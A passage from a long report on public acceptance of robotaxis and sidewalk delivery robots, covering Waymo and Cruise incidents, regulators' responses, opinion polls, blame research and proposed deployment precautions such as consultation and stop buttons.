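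Jackie Fielder, who represented the area on the city's Board of Supervisors, proposed a resolution asking the state to let each county's voters decide whether to allow driverless cars. Some people doubted that the incident mattered, because human drivers kill many cats and no politician proposes a public vote on human drivers. Fielder answered that a human driver can get out, apologise and be held responsible.

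The resolution could not have changed the law by itself, since San Francisco had no more power over robotaxis than before Cruise's collision. KitKat's death gave a sympathetic cause to people who already wanted local control, but a year later they still had no vote. Waymo was still carrying passengers in the city, and state agencies were still deciding where its cars could go.

### School buses

Passing a stopped school bus breaks a much clearer rule. In November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo to report 19 occasions since the start of the school year when Waymo's cars had illegally passed buses stopped for children. At least five came after Waymo said it had updated its software to solve the problem. The district asked the company to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo declined.

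The district could do little more than make requests of the company, because only the state can regulate driverless cars in Texas. But the district had unusually good evidence. Cameras on its buses recorded every violation, so nobody had to rely on bystanders' memories or the company's own count.

Waymo issued a recall that December, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a query to check whether the recall had worked. For almost a year, the official response was to ask for a repair and then check it, while Waymo kept driving in Austin.

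This case counts against the idea that one breach of an important rule is enough to make a community reject an automated system. Most parents would be outraged if a driver passed a stopped school bus even once, and one company's cars did it 19 times in a few months. But the cars didn't hurt any children, the company acknowledged the fault in a formal recall, and the body with the strongest complaint had no power to act on it.

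### California's freeways

Waymo lost part of its permission in November 2026, a year after it began offering freeway trips in California. On 18 May 2026 its cars drove into active construction zones, and the California DMV imposed a restriction. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, made corrections and gradually brought the rides back from late July, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

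On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car seemed to try to get round a Highway Patrol traffic break, in which officers hold traffic back by driving slowly in front of it. A clip of the car spread online, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

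The DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways on 11 November, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesman told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026) that cars had kept entering construction zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. The order will stand until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

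Waymo then went further than the order required and stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The pause was still in force on 18 November. Waymo kept testing cars on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and its driverless service continued on ordinary streets.

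Waymo said neither November incident caused a collision or an injury. The DMV acted because the failure was repeated and because it endangered road workers, who can't easily get out of the way of traffic. Waymo had already had a chance to fix the problem, so the second failure was direct evidence that its correction had not worked. That left the company in a worse position than after the first failure, like the robot that failed again after promising to improve.

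### Waymo's safety figures

Waymo had a large amount of data to set against these incidents. It reported that over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have had. It also reported 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. If these figures are even roughly right, many more people would have been hurt if humans had driven those miles.

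Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so its record partly reflects versions no longer in use. The same objection applies to evidence of faults, since a fault from last year may have been fixed, as Waymo thought in July about its fault in construction zones.

Reimer also argued that robotaxis would need to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. Taken literally, that means at least a tenfold improvement, or 90% fewer crashes. Waymo's figures for serious crashes and for pedestrians would meet that standard, but its 82% reduction in all injury crashes would fall short, at about a five-and-a-half-fold improvement.

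Waymo made this comparison itself, and the result depends on which human drivers and roads it treats as comparable. The comparison can also show little about deaths, because human drivers would be expected to cause too few over the distance Waymo's cars had covered. American drivers have recently killed about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, which works out to about three deaths over that distance.

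The figures have a more basic limitation in this dispute because they count only crashes. They leave out cars that pass a stopped school bus or drive past road workers without hitting anyone. KitKat does not appear in them either. Waymo's average could be excellent even if its cars were dangerous in one uncommon situation. Most of its 270 million miles presumably came from ordinary streets, because passengers had been able to take freeway trips for only about six months before the first pause. The DMV objected to what the cars did around construction zones, and did not dispute that they were safer than human drivers on average.

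Waymo kept expanding after the incidents with the cat and the school buses. In November 2026 it was providing more than half a million rides a week, even without freeways, about twice as many as it reported in the spring of 2025. Much of that growth came from new cities, so it doesn't show how people in San Francisco or Austin reacted to events there.

### New York

New York did not allow Waymo to run a driverless service, even without any such incident. In August 2025 the city let the company test up to eight cars in Manhattan and Downtown Brooklyn with a specialist behind the wheel. State law required a human driver, so Waymo needed the law to change before it could run a driverless service.

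In January 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited commercial robotaxi services outside New York City. Taxi drivers and transport unions opposed the idea, largely because they feared for their jobs. Hochul withdrew it in February because it lacked support in the legislature. The city's testing permit, which officials had extended, then lapsed.

No robotaxi had dragged anyone or passed a school bus in Manhattan. Opponents could point to incidents in California and Texas, but their main objection would have applied even to a robotaxi that never made a mistake. If a Waymo car had run over a well-loved cat in Brooklyn the week before Hochul's decision, many people would now believe the cat's death was the reason for her decision.

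### Who lost permission, and who had the power to withdraw it

| Case | What happened | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Arizona, 2018 | Test car killed a pedestrian | Governor | Testing suspended; Uber left the state |
| Cruise, California, 2023 | Car dragged a woman, and the company's first accounts left this out | DMV | Driverless permits suspended |
| Waymo, San Francisco, 2025 | Car killed a cat | State agencies | Service continued |
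| Waymo, Austin, 2025–26 | Cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses | NHTSA and the state | Recall and further inquiry; service continued |
| Waymo, California, 2026 | Cars repeatedly entered construction zones | DMV | Freeways barred; streets still open |
| Waymo, New York, 2026 | No decisive incident | Governor and legislature | No driverless service |

Candour may help explain why Cruise lost its permits and Waymo kept most of its own, but the two companies' incidents also differed greatly in harm. Cruise's car badly injured a woman, while Waymo's cars on the freeway and near the school buses hurt nobody. A severe enough injury can end a programme even without concealment, as Uber's case shows. The closest comparison to Cruise's case is a collision in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child near a school. Waymo said it had contacted NHTSA the same day. It soon published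 its own account, and it kept its permits. But the child's injuries were minor, so the case is only weak evidence that candour might have helped Cruise.

The kind of fault also mattered. A car that can't tell when someone is trapped underneath it is dangerous on every street, so the DMV could hardly have let Cruise keep operating in only part of San Francisco. Waymo's trouble with construction zones was serious mainly at freeway speeds, so the DMV could ban its cars from freeways and leave the rest of the service alone, and most passengers could still get home. When officials can narrow a permit, they can respond to a breach without ending the service.

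The people with the strongest objections rarely had authority over the companies. San Francisco's officials opposed both companies but could stop neither, and Austin's school district had video of 19 violations but could only write letters. The DMV and Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, acted within days or weeks of deciding to. Both were responding to a danger on the road, but a company had also embarrassed each of them. Ducey had personally vouched for testing in his state, and the DMV had learned about the dragging from another agency.

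Each state's default also mattered. In California, robotaxis keep running until an official finds grounds to stop them, so an incident can be decisive. In New York, they stay off the road until politicians vote to allow them, so opponents didn't need an incident and only had to keep a majority from forming.

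## Surveys, use and street observation: does the public turn away?

If one notorious incident could turn the public against self-driving cars, polls that repeat the same question should show the change. AAA, the American motoring organisation, has repeatedly asked US drivers since 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle.

| AAA poll | Afraid to ride | Timing |
|---|---|---|
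| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| December 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Weeks after Uber's fatal crash in Tempe |
| January 2019 | 71% | |
| 2022 (new method) | 55% | |
| January 2023 | 68% | |
| January 2024 | 66% | Three months after Cruise's collision |
| January 2025 | 61% | |

AAA changed its survey method in 2020 and warned in *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) that the new results were not directly comparable with the old ones.

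### After the death in Tempe

Fear of self-driving cars rose by ten points after Uber's crash, having fallen by 15 points during 2017, as Korosec (2018) reported in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*. AAA questioned 1,014 people for the later poll on 5–8 April, less than three weeks after the crash, according to Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars Still Scare a Majority of Americans*. Each poll had a margin of error of about four points, so chance could explain a difference of five or six points but hardly one of ten.

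Fear of autonomous vehicles rose most among millennial drivers, from 49% to 64%, according to AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018). They had been the most relaxed about the technology, so they had the most room to become more afraid.

Nine months after the April poll, 71% were still afraid (AAA, 2019), so the rise was more than a few weeks of alarm. This is the best polling evidence that an incident can move national opinion.

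Two details weaken AAA's polls as evidence that one crash turned the public away. Five days after Uber's crash, a Tesla driver died in California while using the car's Autopilot, and AAA blamed "high-profile incidents" in the plural. Even after both deaths, fewer drivers were afraid than at the start of 2017, before either crash. The crashes undid about two-thirds of a year's improvement. That is a serious setback, but the public did not turn against something it had welcomed, because most drivers were afraid in every one of these polls.

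### After the Cruise collision

The share of drivers in AAA's surveys who feared self-driving cars barely changed after Cruise's collision in October 2023, even though the collision had everything the single-breach account requires, including a company that left out the worst part of what happened. The share was 68% nine months before the collision and 66% three months after it, according to Carey's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future*. A year later it was 61%, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025), although a fall of that size could be chance.

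The steepest rise in the newer series had come earlier. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that fear rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in January 2023. That jump was bigger than the one after Tempe, and there was no comparable crash to explain it. Someone who saw only the 2022 and 2024 polls would see an eleven-point rise and might well attribute it to Cruise.

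AAA polls once a year, so it could have missed a sharp drop in trust that faded by January. But the reaction to Tempe had not faded after nine months, and a weaker reaction that disappeared within three months would not be much of a rejection.

The polling firm YouGov found that public opinion of driverless cars improved over the same period. It surveyed 1,110 US adult citizens in late November and early December 2024. A larger share were enthusiastic about the cars, thought them safe and supported allowing them in their cities than in September 2023, just before the collision.

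San Francisco should have shown the strongest reaction, because the breach happened there. GrowSF, a local political group with roots in the technology industry, polled the city's voters in September 2023 and found 44% in favour of letting robotaxis operate there. In July 2025 it found 67%. GrowSF supports the technology, so its wording calls for some caution, but that can't easily explain a rise of 23 points between two of its own polls. More importantly, Cruise had gone by 2025, so voters were mostly judging Waymo. The rise is therefore compatible with lasting anger at Cruise, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that one company's breach had turned the city against robotaxis in general.

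### The same people, five years apart

All these polls sample new people each time, so a stable average could hide many individual changes of mind in opposite directions. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) has rare data on the same individuals over time. The foundation surveys about 2,000 drivers every summer, and 316 drivers happened to answer both before and after the Cruise collision, first in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025.

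Each driver chose the level of automation they would be most comfortable owning, from Level 0 (warnings and momentary help) to Level 5 (a car that drives itself anywhere at any time). At Level 4, the car drives itself in some conditions and the driver doesn't have to pay attention. The published percentages imply that 107 of the 316 drivers chose Level 4 or 5 the first time and 80 did the second time. Between the two, 54 people switched from Level 4 or 5 to a lower level, and 27 switched from a lower level to Level 4 or 5.

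People became less keen on the most automated cars, by more than chance would easily produce, but it's unclear whether Cruise contributed. The drivers were also five years older, and older drivers tend to prefer Level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed but the driver stays in charge. Many had probably bought a car with Level 2 features in the meantime and liked it. The foundation cautions that these 316 people don't necessarily represent the country.

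In the foundation's full yearly samples, trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell gradually between 2019 and 2025, as did comfort with robotaxis, while comfort with fully automated trains rose. The foundation suggests that coverage of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes may have shaped these views, but it did not test this. The gradual decline looks more like the effect of many small stories, or of drivers getting used to less ambitious automation, than of a single incident in San Francisco.

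### Asking whether to allow them

People can be afraid to ride in a driverless car without wanting such cars off the streets. YouGov comes closer to measuring opposition to the cars by asking whether people would support or oppose allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town.

| YouGov poll | Support | Oppose | Would feel unsafe as a pedestrian among driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2024 | 32% | 54% | 66% |
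| September 2025 | 24% | 58% | 66% |
| May 2026 | 31% | 51% | 62% |

Waymo had a bad period between the last two polls. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) came weeks before a Waymo car killed KitKat, the San Francisco shop cat. By YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), the company had also recalled its software over school buses, and one of its cars had hit a child in Santa Monica. Support still rose by seven points, slightly more than chance would usually produce. The share who thought widespread driverless cars would increase deaths and injuries fell from 42% to 34%.

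The earlier drop in support, from 32% to 24%, happened when there had been no robotaxi crash as famous as Cruise's. These polls use volunteers from an online panel, weighted to resemble the population, so a change of a few points may mean little. Still, nobody could tell from the numbers alone when the incidents happened.

National polls could still miss a local reaction. Fewer than one in five people in the May 2026 poll thought driverless taxis were available where they lived, and a sample of 1,112 Americans will include perhaps three or four from Austin. Even if every parent in Austin had turned against Waymo over the school buses, the national figure would look the same.

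Long-term comparisons also show low enthusiasm more than a collapse in interest. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* reports that 13% of respondents in an October 2025 Gallup poll thought fully driverless vehicles were the safest option on the road, down from 18% in 2018. The share who would own or lease one stayed at 19%. Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) reports that 56% of adults surveyed in July 2025 said they were unlikely to try a self-driving taxi.

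People can be wary without much local experience of robotaxis. Among the eight countries in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britain had the largest share of uneasy people, at 73%. In YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, most Londoners were also uncomfortable, although they tended to expect the cars to eventually become as safe as human drivers.

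### What the polls leave out

Almost all these questions measure performance trust, asking whether people feel safe or whether the technology will work. When the AAA Foundation asked drivers about their concerns with Level 5 cars in 2025, 81% were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions. The list of concerns did not include whether the cars would obey traffic law or whether the company would tell the truth after a crash, so someone who had concluded from Cruise's missing footage that the company was dishonest could not report that concern.

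The polls are therefore good evidence against the claim that one incident drives whole populations away, but they offer almost no evidence on whether a norm breach does more damage than an equally harmful error. The closest they come is a question about responsibility in AAA's January 2020 survey, in which 57% wanted more public information about who would be legally responsible for crashes, compared with 51% who wanted to hear about laws to make the cars safe.

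### Riders, neighbours and everyone else

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with the idea of riding in one than people who haven't. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 40% of those who had taken a ride would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car, compared with 5% of the rest (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026) found a similar gap among 8,567 adults. In that study, 72% of those who had ridden in one would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of the others. Batur and Pendyala call experience the strongest predictor of comfort.

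These people chose to take a ride, and those who already felt comfortable were more likely to choose it. We therefore can't conclude that a ride makes people more accepting, or that familiarity would protect an operator when something goes wrong.

Selection alone could explain the entire gap in comfort between riders and non-riders. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, about 7% of adults had ridden and about 25% would be comfortable riding alone. If a ride never changed anyone's mind, about 20% of the comfortable people and 2.6% of the uncomfortable ones would need to have ridden to produce the gap, making the comfortable ones roughly eight times as likely to ride. A ratio that large is plausible, since adults aged 25–44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 65, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college education. A ride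 probably does reassure some people, but these surveys can't show how many.

Surveys differ on how many people have ridden in a self-driving vehicle. Pew found 5%, Batur and Pendyala 7% and Gallup 10%, while YouGov found 4% in May 2026. The samples and dates differ, but it also isn't clear who counts as a rider, and some people may be including an airport shuttle or a friend's Tesla.

People have less choice about living near the cars than about riding in them. InsideEVs describes a survey in which 56% of women in Waymo's service areas were more worried about the safety of the technology than about harassment or assault by human drivers, compared with 69% of women elsewhere. These groups also differed from the start, because Waymo has mostly chosen large cities. In YouGov's polls, city residents were already keener on driverless cars than rural residents.

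Living where driverless cars operate does not guarantee much enthusiasm for them either. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026, well after Waymo began carrying passengers there. Only 5% had recently used an autonomous ride-hailing service, and most doubted it was safe, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

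This also limits what we can learn about the public from ridership. Waymo can add rides by serving the same small minority more often, while most people who share the road with its cars never open the app. A rising number of rides is good evidence that customers have not turned away, but it doesn't show whether the other 90% or more of the public has.

About three in four people in Batur and Pendyala's survey thought communities should have a say in how transport uses AI, and people who had ridden in a self-driving car agreed about as often as those who hadn't. A good ride may make people trust the car without persuading them that the company should decide where it operates.

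### How safe people want the cars to be

If people hold self-driving cars to a high standard of safety, a single crash would be more damaging, since even a good record would fall short of that standard. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three studies with 4,566 participants and found that people were reluctant to adopt self-driving cars unless the cars were extremely safe. They traced this partly to algorithm aversion and partly to the better-than-average effect, in which most drivers believe they drive better than most others. Someone who thinks she has half the average driver's risk of crashing would consider a car that cuts the average risk by 40% less safe than her own driving.

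*Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) blames the same illusion for slowing the adoption of driverless cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. But the illusion can't be the main obstacle at the moment. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 72% thought a car they drove themselves was safer to ride in than a driverless one, and 65% thought the same of a car driven by an average person. The share fell by only seven points when people's pride in their own driving was taken out of the comparison.

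In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) gave 499 people scenarios with different levels of traffic risk and asked whether the risk was acceptable. Some judged human-driven vehicles and others self-driving ones. By comparing the levels of risk that equal shares of each group accepted, they estimated that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them. Half the respondents wanted the risk to be about a hundred times lower than today's.

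On Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, its cars would roughly meet the first standard and fall far short of the second. But only 7% of Americans in YouGov's poll thought a driverless car was safer to ride in than one with an average driver, so the dispute is at least as much about whether the cars are safe as about how safe they should be. An incident may matter because it is the only information many people ever get about the cars' safety.

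### Who gets the blame

People seem to blame a machine less than a human when both make a mistake. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) had participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control, one driving and the other able to step in. If only one driver had erred, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. If both had erred, they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues worried that the public would react too weakly to faulty automation, and that juries would then fail to make manufacturers fix it.

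The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits this pattern. Uber's system and its distracted operator both failed. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The prosecutors were applying the law, however, rather than consulting public intuition.

Liu and Du (2022) found a less forgiving reaction in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human-Automation Cooperation*. People judged a crash in a shared-control car more harshly when the automation caused it than when the human did, and they blamed the automation and its makers more than they blamed a human for an equivalent crash. The two results are compatible, because the leniency that Awad and colleagues found appeared only when a human in the car had also failed. A robotaxi has no human driver to share the blame, so the public may react more strongly to a fault after operators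 remove the safety driver than it did to the same fault during testing.

### Delivery robots on the pavement

Pollsters have asked much less about delivery robots, and their questions have mostly been about receiving deliveries. In January 2019, 44% of US drivers told AAA they would be comfortable with fully self-driving vehicles delivering food or packages, while 19% would be comfortable with them carrying their children or loved ones. Pani and colleagues (2020) surveyed 483 consumers in Portland, Oregon, for *Evaluating public acceptance of autonomous delivery robots during COVID-19 pandemic* and found that about 61% would pay extra for robot delivery. This was early in the pandemic, when robots had an obvious appeal as a way to avoid catching the virus from a courier. Neither question is much help in understanding people who never order deliveries and just want to get past a robot.

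In 2021 Pittsburgh hosted a pilot of small delivery robots on its public pavements. For *Sharing the Sidewalk*, Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023) observed the pilot and interviewed passers-by. They saw robots distract and obstruct people, including children and people with dogs, but they also saw people help robots that had got stuck. Many residents had no idea what the robots were for and made up their own explanations. People can hardly give a robot the benefit of the doubt when it blocks their way if nobody has told them who runs it or why it is there.

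Gehrke and colleagues (2023) used video from a university campus in Flagstaff, Arizona, for *Observed sidewalk autonomous delivery robot interactions with pedestrians and bicyclists*. They measured conflict by the time between one party leaving a spot and the other arriving there. A gap of one second, but not ten, means that a robot and a cyclist came close to colliding.

This measure works well for near misses but badly for obstruction. If a woman in a wheelchair finds a robot on the kerb ramp and goes to the next corner instead, she never reaches the spot, so the encounter isn't recorded. The share of encounters that end in "conflict" depends heavily on how conflict is defined. A campus is also an easy test, because many people there are young and mobile and see the robots every day.

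Most encounters are probably too minor to count as either conflict or approval. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, analysed video recordings and found that the most common responses ranged from brief adjustments to practically ignoring the robot. They argue that robots get through busy streets because people make room for them. Those people get nothing for this work. Stepping aside takes a healthy adult a second or two, and she may never think about it, but the same encounter could be the worst part of the day for someone who can't move out of the way.

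### Helping and attacking

In Tallinn, Estonia, delivery robots got stuck in the snow and strangers pushed them free. Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss (2022) studied these rescues in *With a Little Help of Humans*. The rescues are evidence that people don't always resent a machine that fails in public. This fits the distinction between performance errors and norm breaches, since a robot stuck in a snowdrift has failed at its task but wronged nobody. It would be worth studying whether people are as kind to a robot that is stuck across a ramp.

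However, helping a robot doesn't mean consenting to its use. Someone may free one because she pities it, because it is in her way or because a child asked her to, and still vote against the permit.

Attacks on robots are just as hard to interpret. Nomura and colleagues (2016) interviewed 23 children for *Why do children abuse robots?* after seeing children kick, punch and obstruct a robot in a Japanese shopping mall. Many abused it because they were curious about how it would react or simply enjoyed doing so, not because of anything it had done.

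Other attackers do have a grievance. In December 2018 the New York Times reported at least 21 attacks on Waymo's vans in Chandler, Arizona, over about two years. People had slashed tyres, thrown rocks and tried to force the vans off the road, and some said they wanted the company to stop testing in their neighbourhood. The attacks began more than a year before Uber's car killed a woman in neighbouring Tempe, so the crash can't have started them, though it may have encouraged more. Twenty-one attacks in a city of about a quarter of a million people are also weak evidence of what the average resident thought, because a few angry or bored people can cause many incidents.

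### How a small group can win when opinion hasn't moved

A small group can win a ban while average opinion barely changes, because local politics, unlike a poll, does not count everyone equally. Suppose robots begin to block the pavements on a few streets in a city of 100,000 adults. One resident in a hundred goes from mild support to fierce opposition, and nobody else notices. A poll of 1,000 people would move by about one point, well within its margin of error, but the 1,000 residents who changed their minds could fill the council chamber several times over.

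Chicago's petition was smaller still, with roughly 3,700 signatures, or about one for every 700 residents. A citywide poll of 1,000 people would probably include one or two signatories, so a company that relied on surveys of average opinion would not have seen the campaign coming.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. A customer won't spend an evening at a public meeting to defend slightly cheaper deliveries, but a blind resident who has twice walked into a robot might go to oppose them.

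Opponents of driverless taxis also feel more strongly than supporters do. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 30% strongly opposed allowing them locally and 8% strongly supported it. In the same poll, 71% wanted more regulation and 6% wanted less. In a June 2026 poll reported in *Poll* (Ardary, 2026), Texans liked the idea of self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. An official who restricts a service after an incident is therefore unlikely to offend many voters, even if the incident changed nobody's mind.

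The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. In all three YouGov polls, more Americans opposed driverless taxis in their own city than supported them, yet Waymo kept opening in new cities. Most of those opponents had no robotaxis on their street, no specific injury to complain about and no vote on the permit. Someone who tells a pollster that she is "somewhat opposed" may never act on it, and may even take a ride when her train is cancelled.

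## What the evidence implies for deployment

No city appears to have compared two ways of introducing robots, so nobody can say how much any one precaution lowers the chance of rejection. Operators and councils have to rely on laboratory experiments, interviews and case histories, which firmly support some precautions but suggest that others are little more than plausible.

### Asking people before launch

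A company can learn a lot about kerb ramps and other access needs before it deploys a robot. In *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, 12 of whom used wheelchairs. Ten expected to have to back up, change route or leave the pavement to get past a robot, and one explained that his wheelchair could sink into wet grass. Fourteen reacted badly to a picture of several robots on one pavement.

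Some of the participants' answers contradict what an engineer might assume. Three pointed out that a robot that stops for a wheelchair, which seems polite, might stop exactly where they were heading, and steering a manual wheelchair round it takes effort. A wheelchair user may also not see a small robot in time, even though it seems less intrusive than a large one.

The interviews are good evidence of what can go wrong, but they don't show that fixing these problems prevents opposition, since participants were reacting to pictures and videos of robots. They were cheap, though. All 15 cost $300 in gift cards, at $20 per participant, plus the researchers' time. Robotics practitioners told Han and colleagues that companies often deal with accessibility only after problems arise, when changes are presumably most expensive.

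Starship's *Accessibility and Robot Delivery* (2026) describes contacting disability organisations as one of the company's first steps in a new place. Starship has had reason to learn since one of its robots blocked the ramp in Pittsburgh in 2019, but companies can ask for advice without following it.

Boston used local advice to write the permit application that sidewalk delivery robot companies must complete. According to the City of Boston's *Sidewalk delivery robots*, officials consulted the city's disability commission and a pedestrian group, among others. They also held workshops in three libraries, where dozens of children moved around real robots and suggested rules for them. The city was still inviting applications in summer 2026, so there is no outcome to judge yet.

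Consultation is also not consent, because the people consulted can't refuse. No operator could get permission from everyone who uses a pavement. The nearest substitute is a decision made before launch, with an end date, by a body that answers to those people. Glendale had no such decision, and council member Dan Brotman told LAist's *Delivery bots* that the company had never contacted the council. Serve says it notified nearby Long Beach before starting there. Notifying a city takes almost no effort, but it doesn't give the city a choice.

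The evidence that consent protects an operator is weak. Glendale's moratorium fits the idea, but Chicago's council approved its pilot in advance and thousands of residents still signed a petition against it. Many of them had probably never heard of the vote. Asking also carries the risk that people will say no, as they did in Chicago's 1st Ward.

A council that wants to know what residents think should choose whom to survey, because a survey open to everyone attracts those with the strongest feelings. A random sample of 400 would give a margin of error of about five percentage points. But if one resident in fifty uses a wheelchair, that sample would include only about eight wheelchair users, so the council would need to survey them separately.

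Operators should also be careful what they promise. Bryan Reimer, the MIT researcher, told Sataua that robotaxi companies could earn more trust by being open about their limitations, including their reliance on remote staff. This is one expert's opinion, but it fits the experiment in which a robot that broke a promise to improve lost more trust than one that had stayed silent. An operator might be able to promise to clear any blocked ramp within two minutes, but it can't truthfully promise that its robots will never block one. Competitors may still advertise something more impressive.

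### Expanding only when the machines behave well

Boston plans to start with no more than 12 robots and add more gradually if the trial goes safely. The robots should travel no faster than about 5 mph and weigh no more than 150 pounds with cargo. Pennsylvania is much more permissive. According to Han and colleagues, its law defines delivery robots as pedestrians and allows them to travel at 12 mph and weigh 500 pounds without cargo.

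Starting small makes sense because robots that share software can share a fault, and twelve faulty robots would block fewer ramps than a thousand would. But it also slows growth, which matters most to companies that need many deliveries to cover their fixed costs.

California also makes robotaxi companies expand in stages. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules under which a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. A company testing cars must complete 50,000 miles at each stage and present a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe. Fifty cars driving 100 miles a day would cover that distance in ten days. The mileage shows that a company has some experience, but not how its cars behave around other people.

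Crash counts don't show this either, because they don't record pedestrians making way for delivery robots without getting the same courtesy back. The street study *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) also observed this behavior.

A blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed the same gap for robotaxis. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

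The DMV used to learn of stranded cars only from social media and the news. Companies must now report them and say whether a car blocked an emergency vehicle. But a stop counts only if the car can't continue and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. Waymo's cars eventually finished their trips after the blackout, so many of those 1,593 stops might not have counted.

Definitions can cause similar trouble on pavements. The Los Angeles Department of Transportation's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules & Guidelines* (2021) classes a robot as "dwelling" if it is inactive for up to an hour and as "parking" after that. But someone waiting in the road to use a kerb ramp needs it before the lights change. A useful measure would therefore count each time a robot blocks a ramp for more than a few seconds, forces someone off the pavement or delays an emergency crew.

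Even with good definitions, a small trial may include too few of the encounters that matter. Suppose a city wants to be 95% confident that robots obstruct wheelchair users in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. It needs to observe about 3,000 encounters with wheelchair users without a single obstruction. If 12 robots each meet 100 people a day, they will have 3,000 encounters with people in two and a half days. But if one person in 200 uses a wheelchair, the robots will meet six wheelchair users a day, and the test will take 500 days.

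The city could get an answer sooner by paying wheelchair users to take part in staged crossings. A hundred crossings a day would finish the test in a month. This would cost more than waiting for complaints, but it would avoid using unwilling residents as test subjects.

### Letting bystanders stop or report a machine

Several participants in Han and colleagues' study wanted a button or voice command that would make a robot leave the pavement. Two wanted a way to contact the operator directly, and suggested that if nobody answered, the robot should explain how to disable it and move it aside. A command would be more useful than a handle to a person in a wheelchair, who could hardly drag a 150-pound robot off a ramp.

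Some passers-by will help a robot if they can. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), researchers watched a street robot for 15.5 hours and saw 29 people step in when it was uncertain what to do. The experiments on adjustable forecasts suggest that people tolerate an imperfect machine better when they have some control over it. Neither result shows that a stop button would make residents more willing to accept robots. The best argument for the button is that it could get someone out of danger.

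The main drawback of a public stop button is that people could abuse it. Activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis with traffic cones, and bored teenagers might press a stop button for fun. A button that made the robot clear a ramp it was blocking and connected the person to staff would be less tempting to misuse than one that shut the robot down.

California has given emergency crews better access to robotaxi companies than pedestrians have. The companies' remote staff must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Local officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes of being notified.

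Since July 2026, California police have been able to report a self-driving vehicle's traffic violation with a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). But the notice carries no set penalty, and police don't have to send the DMV a copy, according to the Assembly's paper. The DMV therefore still relies on manufacturers to forward notices about their own vehicles, which is risky given that Cruise left out information before.

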